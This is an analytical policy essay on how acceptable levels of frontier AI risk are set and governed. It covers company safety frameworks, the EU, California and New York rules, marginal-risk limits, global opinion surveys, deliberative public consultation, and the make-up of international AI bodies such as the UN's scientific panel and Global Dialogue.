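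Outsiders can see only part of the evidence on risk. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR, an independent evaluator, was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers. The Kenyan or Indonesian government could not check the conclusions against the redacted evidence and would have to rely on METR's judgment.

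### What the law adds

The EU's AI Act requires companies to assess and reduce "systemic risks" from the most powerful general-purpose models. Companies can show compliance by signing a code of practice, which the EU published in July 2025 after a drafting process open to outside groups. Under the code, a company must define measurable tiers of risk for each danger, based at least on what the model can do, and include one tier above the model's current level. It must also justify its criteria for accepting a risk, leave a safety margin, and hold the model back if the risk is unacceptable.

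The code does not specify where the tiers should lie. A company must disclose whether outsiders, including governments, have any influence on its decision to go ahead, but it doesn't have to give them any influence. It must also use "state of the art" methods to model risk, but *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* notes that the code doesn't define this term and experts disagree on what it means. The company proposes the limit, though the EU's AI Office can challenge its reasoning, which is more than any voluntary framework allows.

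California's SB 53, a law of September 2025, defines catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

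New York's legislature originally defined "critical harm" in its RAISE Act as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people or at least $1 billion in damage. The governor then negotiated amendments that brought the definition close to California's.

| Source | The harm it describes |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's framework, as graded in 2025 | Thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage |
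| xAI's framework, as graded in 2025 | More than 100 deaths or over $1 billion of damage, from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism |
| Anthropic's current policy | Threats to human existence, or "fundamental destabilization of global systems" |
| California's SB 53 | More than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or over $1 billion of property damage, in one incident |

None of these definitions includes a maximum probability. Unlike HSE's numbers, California's determine which risks a large developer must address in its published framework, and do not prohibit a release that exceeds them. Stelling and colleagues report that a developer can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, although it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. The possible fines give a company's promises some force, but could also discourage it from making precise ones.

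According to Levy and Perl, China's binding rules on AI depend mainly on a system's power to shape political opinion. Less formal documents address frontier risks. In 2025 the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing-based consultancy, proposed a nonbinding framework with two kinds of limit. Crossing a "yellow line" is an early warning that calls for stronger safeguards. If a "red line" is crossed, the developer should suspend development or deployment. The laboratory then tested recent models and found that some had crossed yellow lines but none had crossed a red line. Like Western frameworks, this one covers cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and loss of control, and that overlap might give negotiators a starting point.

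### Marginal risk

Many company frameworks measure a model's risk against what is already available. Stelling and colleagues found clauses that do this in the OpenAI and Anthropic frameworks they graded. Meta's promise to stop development applied only if a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe.

If anyone can download a model that writes working malware, a company that withholds an equally capable one protects very few people and deprives its customers of the benefits. Anthropic also describes a collective action problem. If one developer stops to add safeguards while the others continue, the developers with the weakest protections determine how fast development proceeds, and the cautious one loses its ability to do safety research at the frontier. For this reason, Anthropic's 2026 rewrite dropped an earlier commitment to reduce its own models' risk to an acceptable level regardless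 of what its competitors did.

As in the power-grid example, the problem is that the baseline rises with each release. If the limit is a percentage, the increases also compound. Suppose the world has 100 serious AI-assisted attacks a year, and a rule allows each new release to add 10% to the current number. The first release may raise it to 110, and the second to 121. After ten releases, the number can reach 100 × 1.1¹⁰, or about 259, even if every release complies with the rule.

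Measuring each release's 10% increase from the original 100 attacks would slow the growth, but ten releases could still double the number of attacks. Capping the total at 110 would prevent that, but the first company to release a model might use up the whole allowance, so someone would have to divide it among companies, and perhaps among countries.

These figures are what the rule permits, not a forecast. Attackers may switch from an old model to a new one, in which case the new model adds less than its full risk. Even so, Koessler and colleagues warn that companies could lead one another to act recklessly if each counts the models it expects competitors to release when judging how much risk its own model adds. They also want limits on marginal risk set in absolute numbers, because percentages mislead. For example, a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths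 from shark attacks.

Anthropic's current policy sets conditions on the argument that the company can go ahead because it adds little to the industry's total risk. If Anthropic concludes that the total risk is high and goes ahead partly for this reason, it must publish how its models and safeguards compare with its competitors' and what it has done to encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major role in the decision, Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must both approve. If Anthropic has a clear lead in highly capable models, it must make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, and delay development as needed.

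GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* concludes that being honest about these constraints was better than making a promise Anthropic would not keep in practice, but raises the concern that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. A company can defensibly make its restraint conditional on its rivals' restraint, because it cannot control them. This reasoning is a weaker excuse for the United States and China, which together host most of those rivals and could cap the total risk.

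### A public maximum failure rate

Levy and Perl propose separating the choice of a limit from checking it. A public authority would first choose and publish a maximum probability of failure and the conditions under which it applies. Testers would then estimate the system's failure rate statistically, without needing to see inside the model, and certify the system only if the upper bound on that estimate was below the maximum.

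The method makes many small random changes to an input and records how close the system comes to a wrong answer. Levy and Perl demonstrate it on an automatic braking system for cars. In earlier work on small networks for avoiding aircraft collisions, the estimated failure rate was within 1% of the exact rate, which researchers could calculate for those networks.

This method would be hard to extend to the worst risks from general-purpose AI. It assumes that failures are random, and Levy and Perl do not claim that it covers deliberate attacks. It also relies on an assumption about how a network's confidence scores are distributed, which they acknowledge does not always hold.

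Measuring small failure rates also takes huge samples. The method bounds its error with a standard formula, Hoeffding's inequality. Under that formula, estimating an average to within one percentage point with 95% confidence takes about 18,400 independent samples, and getting within a tenth of a point takes about 1.8 million. The sampling may be manageable for checking that a chatbot refuses a certain kind of request 99% of the time, but not for checking a limit of one in a billion.

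The division of labour is useful even where the statistics don't help. Engineers would no longer decide how much failure is acceptable while appearing only to measure it, and people who disagreed with the limit would know where to direct their objections.

### Limits on how far AI may exceed people

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that each company adopt "common limits" based on perplexity and other measurements, according to *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). A company would not cross a limit until it had reached a set milestone in its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour.

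Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If a model typically gives the correct next word a probability of one in eight, its perplexity is 8. A better model has a lower perplexity. Companies calculate it after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from huge amounts of text.

On 30 November, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argued for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Companies would have to show they had sufficient safeguards before passing each limit. Altman added that the limits could rise as human capabilities and confidence in safety measures grew, according to Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*. Downes (2026), in a commentary also titled *People must remain in control of the future*, called this a fancy way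 of saying there are no limits. That criticism is fair if each company decides when its own safeguards are sufficient, but too harsh if someone independent decides.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December, welcoming shared measures and publishing Anthropic's figures, which companies rarely do. But Kaplan argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, because it ignores reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve scientific problems and write code. Companies could also easily game the measure, and a limit based on it would push them towards more reinforcement learning.

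Suppose models may not go below a perplexity of 5 and a company's model reaches 5.1. The company could stop pretraining and use its computing power for reinforcement learning instead. The model might become much better at hacking while its official figure stayed at 5.1. Perplexity also has no obvious point at which a model is too far ahead of people, so someone would have to choose one.

Anthropic had announced its own limits a few hours before OpenAI's essay appeared. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models. Anthropic also delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks and promised to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones.

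In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) asked for laws that would go further, including outside testing and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next. Amodei runs Anthropic and could impose the longer wait there without a law, but by Anthropic's reasoning about collective action, the wait would make more sense under a rule that also bound its competitors.

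## What AI risks do people in different countries accept, and how can they be asked?

AI companies' frameworks show almost no sign of public input on how much risk to accept. Pollsters ask people in dozens of countries about AI, but nearly always about their hopes and worries rather than how much risk they would accept.

Two large surveys published within a week of each other in September 2026 had results that seemed to conflict. The Pew Research Center, a US pollster, questioned more than 50,000 people in 37 countries. In the median country, 37% were more concerned than excited about AI and 41% were equally concerned and excited, according to The News International's *Do people trust China more than the US on AI?* (2026). Gallup, another US pollster, worked with Microsoft to survey a different set of 37 countries. In 34 of them, more adults had positive than negative feelings about AI, as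 Chalfant (2026) reported in *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds*.

Much of the disagreement between surveys probably comes from their questions. Pew asks people to weigh concern against excitement about the growing use of AI in daily life, while Gallup compares positive and negative emotions. Someone who enjoys using a chatbot but fears for a daughter's career could be counted as "concerned" by Pew and "positive" by Gallup. Ipsos (2026), a survey of 32 countries, measured nervousness and excitement separately. Among people under 35, 52% were nervous about AI and 56% were excited, so at least 8% were both.

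Survey results from different years are comparable only when the question and the countries stay the same. *Concern and excitement about AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) reported that a median of 34% of people across 25 countries were mainly concerned and 16% mainly excited. The median for concern rose to 37% in 2026, but that survey covered more countries, which may be the only reason for the rise. The trend is clearer in the United States, where Pew Research Center found that 52% were more concerned than excited in June 2026, up from 37% in 2021.

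### Richer countries worry more, with exceptions

Lippert (2026) reported in *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* that concern about AI's effect on jobs was especially widespread in high-income countries. In Australia, South Korea and the United States, about seven in ten adults or more expected AI to cause job losses over the next two decades.

Gallup found a similar divide and called it the "Paradox of the Worried West". The Netherlands, Canada, Britain, New Zealand, Ireland and Malta all ranked near the top for worry, according to *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway* (Gault, 2026). But negative feelings outweighed positive ones only in the United States and in two places that are not rich, Egypt and Palestine.

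The Global South is not uniformly optimistic about AI. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey, about half of Brazilians were mainly concerned about AI, as many as in the United States, compared with only 16% of South Koreans. In 2019, the World Risk Poll, which Gallup runs for the British charity Lloyd's Register Foundation, asked people in 142 countries whether AI would mostly help or mostly harm people over the next 20 years. About half of those in Latin America expected mostly harm, about the same share as in North America and far more than in East Asia, though this poll predates ChatGPT.

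Pew also surveyed only high- and middle-income countries. Its figures cannot tell anyone what people in Malawi think.

### Why the differences are hard to explain

People in poorer countries may expect more from AI. A chatbot that gives passable medical advice is more useful in a district with one doctor than in a city with many. In 25 of the 37 countries Gallup surveyed, most adults who knew about AI expected it to improve their daily lives. People in rich countries may also have more to lose, since more of them do office work that AI can take over. GZERO Media reported that fears about white-collar and entry-level jobs were especially acute in advanced economies, based on a June 2026 poll by the research firm Public First. Both findings fit these explanations but don't prove them, because people who like AI for some other reason would also tend to predict benefits.

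Pew's Moira Fagan points instead to how much people have heard or read about AI. People in wealthier countries are more likely to have heard or read a lot, and those who have are more likely to expect job losses. People in wealthier countries also use AI more. The Star's *AI use surges globally but rich-poor divide widens, Microsoft says* (2026) reports Microsoft's estimate that 27.5% of working-age people in developed countries used a generative AI tool in early 2026, compared with 15.4% in developing countries.

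But hearing about AI seems to go with more worry, and using it with less. Gallup found that frequent users trusted AI more and worried less, but could not tell whether using AI reassures people or whether less worried people use it more. The United States, where worry is high, ranked only 21st in the world for AI use in Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026), with 31.3% of working-age people using it, though Americans hear a great deal about AI disasters.

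Trust in government may also help explain why people in some countries worry less about AI. In Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* (2025), 89% of Indians trusted their own country to regulate AI well, compared with 22% of Greeks, who were among the most worried. A person who expects the authorities to catch problems can reasonably worry less about the technology. But nobody has separated this explanation from the others, and Gallup's measure of "trust" covers only whether AI gives accurate information.

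Some of the gap could also come from who answers. An online survey cannot reach people without internet access, and in a poor country the people it does reach are likely to be younger, richer and keener on technology. *Key findings on public attitudes towards AI* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025) reports that 66% of respondents used AI regularly in an online survey of 47 countries for the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG. A year later, Microsoft estimated that 17.8% of the world's working-age population used AI. The two studies define AI use differently and cover different countries, but such a large difference suggests that online respondents are unusual.

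Sampling cannot fully explain why surveys find more worry about AI in rich countries, because Pew and Gallup found the same pattern while interviewing people in poorer countries mostly by telephone or in person. Their results can still mislead when a figure covers only people who have heard of AI. If 60% of a country's adults have heard of AI and 70% of those expect it to help them, the reported figure may be 70%, though that group is only 42% of all adults. Lau and Nugroho, in *How Gallup Developed Global Survey Questions About AI*, acknowledge that a question that is clear in one country may confuse people in another where few know about AI.

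People's general mood may also affect their answers. Gallup's Pablo Diego-Rosell suggested that respondents who are already under stress, as many in Palestine are, may carry that stress into questions about AI. So a negotiator would be wrong to treat low worry in, say, Indonesia as consent to a looser limit.

### Whom people trust to regulate

Pew also found that in seven middle-income countries, a median of 43% trusted China to regulate AI responsibly, compared with 35% for the United States and 34% for the European Union. China was the most trusted of the three in countries including Bangladesh, Malaysia, Pakistan and Sri Lanka. Fagan linked this to increasingly favourable views of China in general, so the answers may have little to do with Chinese AI policy.

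*The world thinks China is winning the AI race* (Constantin, 2026) reports on Public First's poll of 18,000 people in 15 countries. Most respondents thought China led the United States in AI capability, but China trailed on trust.

Even in Pew's seven countries, trust in China to regulate AI is 43%, less than a majority. If people in those countries trust none of the three big regulators to set rules for them, their governments have a reason to want a say.

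### Why worry cannot be turned into a limit

None of these surveys established what probability of severe harm people would accept, and it can't be calculated from their answers. Two people can both say they are "more concerned than excited" and still have very different limits. One might think AI adds five percentage points to the yearly chance of a long blackout and be willing to accept four, while the other thinks it adds a hundredth of a point and would accept no increase.

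People can also expect a harm and still accept it. In 2026, most South Koreans expected AI to lead to job losses, yet the year before, few were mainly concerned about AI. They may think the benefits are worth it, or that other people will bear the losses.

Some national polls ask how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe. The answers show how large people believe the risk is, which specialists are better placed to estimate, but not how much risk people would accept. They also depend on the options offered. If the options run from 1 in 10 to 1 in 10,000, an unsure respondent may pick something in the middle, such as 1 in 1,000. If they run from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in a billion, the same person may pick 1 in a million. Very small probabilities are hard to tell apart, so few people have a view settled enough to keep the options from swaying them.

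Wording can affect answers to a simple choice too. In a 21-country survey that Ipsos conducted for Google in autumn 2025, 58% preferred advancing science through AI innovation and 41% preferred protecting affected industries through regulation. The second option mentions industries but not patients, children or people who might lose power. If it had offered "protecting the public from serious accidents" instead, the majority might well have been different.

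A better question would present a concrete trade-off. In the power-grid example, respondents could choose between releasing the flaw-finding model now, with its benefits for software security and research, and waiting a year. The pollster would tell them that out of 1,000 countries like theirs, 20 would have a serious blackout this year without the release and 21 with it. Other respondents would see 25 or 40 instead of 21, and the pollster would look for the number at which most people prefer to wait. Economists use such choice experiments to value road safety. The method gives a number for the risk people accept, but only for that benefit and that harm, and the question is still hard for someone who has ten minutes and has never thought about the subject.

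### How deliberation works

Deliberative methods give people more time and information before asking them to decide. The details vary, but a typical process goes like this:

1. The organisers fix a question and the population it concerns, then invite people at random. From those who accept, they draw a group that matches the population in age, sex, region and so on. They usually pay participants, so that people who can't afford to give up a weekend can come.
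2. They send out briefing material. Specialists and campaigners who disagree with one another check it for balance.
3. Participants answer a questionnaire before any discussion.
4. They talk in small groups, with a moderator who keeps the loudest person from taking over, and agree on questions to ask.
5. A panel of experts with differing views answers those questions in front of everyone, and the groups meet again.
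6. In a deliberative poll, participants privately answer the original questionnaire again, and the organisers report how opinions moved. In a citizens' assembly, participants write recommendations together and vote on them.

A careful organiser also questions a similar group that did not take part in the discussion. If both groups become more worried over the same month, the cause may be a news story rather than the discussion.

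Choosing whom to ask is harder for an international question than for a national one. A lottery that gave everyone in the world an equal chance would fill about 350 of 1,000 places with people from India and China. Malawi would get about three places, and Fiji probably none. Giving each country the same number of places would include Fiji, but it would make a Fijian more than a thousand times as likely to be selected as an Indian. The organizers of a global assembly on AI have to choose one of these methods or combine them before the assembly meets.

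### What companies and developers did with the answers

In June 2023 the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit that works with AI companies, asked 1,000 Americans, representative of the country in age, gender, income and region, what mattered most to them in keeping the public safe from AI. Participants saw two statements at a time, picked the one they preferred, and could add statements of their own. The top-ranked of the 136 statements was a warning against relying on something people do not understand. Participants cared more about oversight and governance than about any single danger, and ranked objections to regulation last, according to *Participatory AI Risk Prioritization* (2023).

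Participants ranked problems without full deliberation. Only six people went on to a roundtable with OpenAI, and the organisers recruited them from volunteers. A ranking also cannot set a limit, because it shows which problems people put first but not how much of each problem they would accept.

OpenAI had agreed to attend the roundtable and respond to the findings. In its reply, it agreed that overreliance on AI needed more thorough evaluation, noted that it had discussed the problem in an earlier document, and listed other projects for gathering public input. It did not name any change it would make to a model or safety policy because of what the 1,000 people had said.

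Anthropic's experiment that year had a small but more traceable effect. About 1,000 Americans proposed and voted on principles for a chatbot to follow. Anthropic removed duplicates, reworded the principles slightly and used them to train a research model. *Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2025) reports that Anthropic later used one of the principles to train a model that it released. It is hard to know whether Anthropic would have written something similar anyway.

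Meta and Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab brought together 1,500 people from six countries, including Brazil, Germany and India, in two forums about AI chatbots and agents (systems that carry out tasks for their users). Participants received briefing material, talked in small groups and questioned experts. In *Let the Public Govern AI*, Siu (2025) reports that they were open to many uses of chatbots as long as people were properly informed. Siu helps to run the lab and has organised hundreds of such forums, so she is well informed but not neutral. She does not name a product or rule that Meta changed as a result.

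In 2025 the lab announced a similar forum with six companies, including Microsoft, Cohere and PayPal. One aim was to show the companies directly what users want from AI agents. Learning this is useful, but it is closer to market research than to a decision about acceptable risk, because people who have never used an agent could still lose their electricity in an AI-assisted cyberattack.

In 2025, the British innovation charity Nesta asked the public whether the risks of two AI tools were socially acceptable, and with what safeguards. The tools were Consult, which analyses responses to government consultations, and Magic Notes, which handles paperwork for social workers. In 36 workshops, 281 people watched videos, discussed the tools with experts and produced a label for each tool that summarised public confidence in it and recommended safeguards. The developers of both tools accepted every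 recommendation.

Nesta's result is the best evidence here that people can judge AI risks usefully and be heard, though both developers had staff on the project's advisory group and were probably already willing to listen. The stakes were also much lower than for a frontier model, since a bad summary can do serious harm to a vulnerable family but will not shut down a power grid in another country.

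The Collective Intelligence Project also runs the widest exercise, a series called Global Dialogues. By the end of 2025 it had held seven rounds with more than 6,000 people in 70 countries, according to its *2025 Global Dialogues Index*. An eighth round, on sharing the wealth from AI, drew 1,041 people in 64 countries, according to its *Built on Shared Knowledge*. Participants answer online through an AI-supported interface, so the deliberation is less intensive than a weekend with experts.

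A round of 1,000 people is big enough to estimate an average for the whole sample, but spread over 70 countries it comes to about 14 people each. Even if those 14 were a random sample, the margin of error would be about 26 percentage points. If half of them supported a strict limit, the true figure for their country could be anywhere from about 24% to 76%. The dialogues can show which concerns turn up in many places, but they are too small to show a government such as Kenya's what its own people want.

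### When participation improves a decision

There is much more experience with public participation in environmental decisions, such as how to clean up toxic waste or manage rivers, than in decisions about AI. The US National Research Council reviewed this experience in *Public Participation in Environmental Assessment and Decision Making* (2008). It concluded that when agencies handle participation well, it improves decisions, makes people more likely to see them as legitimate, and leaves everyone involved better able to deal with the next problem. It also found that poorly run participation can make decisions worse and increase mistrust.

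The Council's advice on involving the public well is mostly for the agency in charge, which should be clear about the purpose, commit to using the results, provide enough money and staff, and begin early enough for the answers to matter. It should involve the full range of affected people and let them help define the problem. Scientists should explain their assumptions and uncertainties, and the public's values should influence what they study.

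The 2023 exercise for OpenAI falls short of these standards. The company promised a response but not a decision, and the participants came from one country, although it sells its products in most of the world. Nesta's pilots do better because the developers had a specific use to decide on and could still change it.

This evidence comes largely from the United States, where an agency usually had a legal duty to make the decision and people could challenge it in court. It also consists mostly of case studies, and agencies that listen well may also do other things that improve their decisions. No comparable evidence exists for international AI rules.

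### Objections, and how far the replies go

People know little about AI. At the OpenAI roundtable, one participant learned for the first time that chatbots do not generally learn directly from their conversations with users, and wished the company had made this easier to find out. That person would be poorly placed to estimate how often a model could break into a hospital network, but specialists can supply the estimate, with its uncertainty, and participants can decide whether the benefit is worth the risk. Siu says that deliberation leaves people better informed and better able to weigh trade-offs. This approach works less well when specialists disagree by a factor of a thousand, as they may for the worst AI risks, because participants then have to judge which experts to believe.

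Organisers also shape the answers. In the 2023 exercise they wrote 92 of the 136 statements, although the five that ranked highest all came from participants. One of the rules they had announced excluded any statement they could not act on, and their example was that humankind should not be dabbling in AI at all. This rule is sensible for designing safety tests, but it removes from the start the view of anyone whose acceptable level of risk is zero. Organisers of an international process could let opponents and supporters of AI jointly approve the question and the briefing, and could publish whatever they leave out. They should also say who paid. Companies that pay for forums about their own products have an interest in the answers, and the Future of Life Institute, which funded Nesta's pilots, campaigns for tighter control of AI.

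Asking the public is also expensive. Nesta needed 36 workshops to assess two fairly simple tools, and developers release new frontier models every few months, so repeating this for every release in every country is not feasible. It makes more sense to ask about trade-offs that change slowly, such as how much extra risk of a blackout people would accept for better medical care. Regulators could then work out capability thresholds from the answers and repeat the exercise every few years. Poorer countries would still need help with the cost, and it would matter whether that help came from a developer.

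The objection that participants have no power is the most damaging, and better workshops do not answer it. Ovadya and colleagues classify processes by how much authority the decision-maker gives up. Applied to a limit on models that find software flaws, their levels would look like this:

| Level | What the public process does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | The company sets the limit. |
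| 1 | Advises | The company convenes a panel when it wants to and interprets the advice. |
| 2 | Writes the decision | The panel's limit takes effect unless the company amends or vetoes it under rules fixed beforehand. |
| 3 | Decides | The panel's limit is binding if it is feasible. |
| 4 | Starts automatically | Any model that passes a set capability threshold triggers a binding panel. |
| 5 | Governs itself | Public bodies also decide when and how panels meet. |

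The exercises for OpenAI and Anthropic were at level 1. Nesta's pilots were formally at level 1 too, because the developers could have refused the recommendations. Ovadya and colleagues do not think a higher level is always better, since a binding decision from an unrepresentative or badly informed panel could do real damage, which is a good reason to start with advice.

Level 2 would be a modest next step for a single trade-off. The company or regulator would have to state its grounds for a veto before it knew the result, and explain any veto it used. A panel in Nairobi could then see whether its answer had changed the limit. Someone with authority over the developer would still have to agree to this, and at present that means the company itself or its home government.

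## Which countries make international AI rules, and what do the others ask for?

Governments can agree on limits for AI and apply them to the companies they host, whereas a citizens' panel in Nairobi cannot bind a developer in California. Most governments have had little part in such agreements. *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), a report by the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI, examined which of the UN's 193 member states had joined each of seven prominent AI initiatives. Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States had joined all seven, while 118 states had joined none.

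### Where the figure of 118 comes from

The advisory body, a group of experts convened by the UN Secretary-General, chose these initiatives:

- the OECD's AI principles (2019)
- the AI principles of the G20, a forum of large economies (2019)
- the group that drafted an AI convention for the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation (2022–2024)
- a declaration by ministers of the Global Partnership on AI, a club of mostly rich countries (2022)
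- a statement by ministers of the G7, a group of seven rich democracies (2023)
- the declarations from the first two AI safety summits, at Bletchley Park (2023) and Seoul (2024)

A state scored a point for each text it had endorsed, and for taking part in the drafting group. It got no credit merely for belonging to the European Union or the African Union. The results varied enormously by region:

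| UN regional group | Member states | In none of the seven | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western Europe and others (including the US, Canada and Australia) | 29 | 0 | 0% |
| Eastern Europe | 23 | 1 | 4% |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 33 | 25 | 76% |
| Asia and the Pacific | 54 | 44 | 81% |
| Africa | 54 | 48 | 89% |

The total depends heavily on the advisory body's decision to exclude the UN's own texts, namely UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics and two General Assembly resolutions from 2024. If it had included them, hardly any state would have scored zero. There is a case for excluding them, since a resolution adopted by consensus doesn't show who shaped it. But the advisory body was also recommending new UN institutions, and counting only non-UN initiatives was likely to make those institutions look necessary.

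The top score is also partly an artefact of eligibility, because only G7 members could join the G7 statement. China and India therefore could not have scored seven. Two countries outside the G7 had joined all six other initiatives, so excluding the statement would raise the number of countries in every initiative from seven to nine. The number in none would stay at 118, because every G7 member had joined at least one other initiative.

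The Council of Europe's convention also widens the gap between regions. The advisory body excluded purely regional texts, such as the African Union's AI strategy, but included the convention, which countries outside Europe had helped to draft. The council has 46 European members, so almost every European state earned at least one point. San Marino, for example, would probably have scored zero without the convention.

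The count also gives San Marino and India equal weight. China, India, Indonesia and Brazil all belong to the G20, so most of the world's people live in a country that had joined at least one initiative. Still, the 118 countries that had joined none included Pakistan, Bangladesh and Ethiopia, each with more than 100 million people.

Many more countries have taken part in international AI discussions since 2024. In July 2026 the UN held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva, and 163 countries sent delegations, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published*. About 30 UN members stayed away, so even if all of them were among the 118, about 88 of the 118 attended. The EU's diplomatic service (EEAS) counted more than 170 countries in *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit* (2026), perhaps because it included countries whose attendees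 came without an official delegation.

That is a big change in two years, but the two figures measure different things. The advisory body mostly counted endorsements of a text, and a state can attend a meeting without endorsing anything.

### Who attends, who writes and who votes

A country that takes part may be able to speak, supply evidence, write the text or vote on it. Few bodies offer all four.

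| Body | Who writes the text | What participating countries can do | What they vote on |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Global Dialogue | Two co-chairs write a summary | Speak and send written views | Nothing |
| UN scientific panel | 40 experts | Supply research for the experts to assess | The General Assembly votes on the members |
| International AI Safety Report | Independent writers | Send technical feedback through a nominee | Nothing |
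| Network of government AI institutes | Member institutes | Test models together and compare methods | No binding rules |
| International standards committees | Experts whom national standards bodies nominate | Propose, comment and object | Draft standards |

The Dialogue is the most open of these. ITU's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026), a press release from the UN's agency for digital technologies, promised every government an equal seat and developing countries "full standing to shape outcomes". Organisations and individuals sent more than 1,500 written submissions beforehand. But the Dialogue's mandate is to exchange experience and build common approaches, so participants had no rules to vote on.

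The ambassadors of two small states, El Salvador and Estonia, chaired the first Dialogue and wrote its summary. The co-chairs of the second, in May 2027, include the ambassador of Saint Kitts and Nevis, a country of about 50,000 people, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. El Salvador and Saint Kitts and Nevis both belong to the 118. The summary isn't binding, but co-chairs have real influence over its text because they decide which points count as common ground.

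The UN's 40-member scientific panel publishes an annual assessment of AI's opportunities, risks and impacts. More than 2,600 people applied or were nominated through an open call. The Secretary-General recommended 40 of them to the General Assembly after an independent review. Members serve three-year terms in a personal capacity and do not represent their countries.

The panel's members come from a fairly broad range of countries. The United Nations' *Panel Members* lists eight people from Africa, ten from Asia and the Pacific, four from Latin America and the Caribbean, three from Eastern Europe, and 15 from Western Europe and the other countries in its group. Seven are from countries among the 118: Burkina Faso, Cabo Verde, Ethiopia, Iran, Pakistan, Saint Kitts and Nevis, and Uganda. The 118 countries make up 61% of the UN's members, but their nationals make up 18% of the panel.

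Kherroubi Garcia (2026), however, found in *Diversity of Thought and Experience* that nine members were based in the United States and over half in Europe or North America. Only three of the eight Africans were based in Africa, and one of them leads a Microsoft laboratory in Kenya. Other members work for Google DeepMind, Meta and Salesforce.

Kherroubi Garcia points out that people keep their knowledge of home when they move, and a Senegalese professor at Princeton may understand Dakar far better than an American colleague. But that professor is less likely than someone working in Senegal to know, for example, what went wrong when a ministry there installed a chatbot last month. If a panel has to assess AI's effects in poor countries, where its members work matters as well as their nationalities.

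The February 2026 vote to appoint the panel is one of the few times states have gone on record about an international AI body. The United States asked for a recorded vote and called the panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* (2026). There were 117 votes in favour. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. Ukraine supported the panel but objected to its Russian member, a manager at a state-owned bank.

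The other 72 UN members recorded no vote. Some may have been absent and others may not have wanted to displease the United States, but the tally doesn't show which. The 117 votes show broad support for having the panel, though not that 117 governments helped choose its members, because they voted on the list as a whole.

The *International AI Safety Report* has a narrower base, with an advisory panel nominated by more than 30 countries and organisations. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, chairs the report and co-chairs the UN panel with the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa. His dual role may help the report and the UN panel avoid contradicting each other by accident, but a government that distrusts his view of AI risk will find it in both.

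A report may also list contributors from many countries but be written by only a few people. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), from the Beijing-based World Internet Conference, called for a framework centred on the UN. The report's contributors included people from Sri Lanka and Brazil, but everyone in the writing group came from the conference or a Chinese institution.

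Government AI institutes have the best access to models. Their international network began in 2024 with ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Kenya was the only African member and the only one that was not rich. Members work out how to test a model for dangerous abilities, though the network does not write binding rules. This work matters because a capability threshold has little meaning until someone decides which test to use.

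Countries can also gain the same kind of influence, more slowly, through technical standards. The advisory body counted three AI-related standards from the main international organisations in 2018 and 117 by June 2024. It also found that these organisations had not agreed on definitions of terms such as "safety". Countries take part through their national standards bodies. Participating members of a committee must vote on drafts and are expected to send experts, while observers receive the documents and may comment. The experts' employers usually pay for their time, which favours countries with large technology companies.

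### China's new organisation

China has built a body with a very different membership. On 16 July 2026, nine days after the Dialogue ended, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to create the World AI Cooperation Organization. According to AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026), the signatories included ten African and twelve Asian countries, as well as Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela.

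Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) reports that eight more countries signed by the end of the month: Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam. Of these, only Georgia had joined any of the seven initiatives in the UN count. EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026) put the number of founding members at 38 in November. China was the first to ratify, on 6 November, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026).

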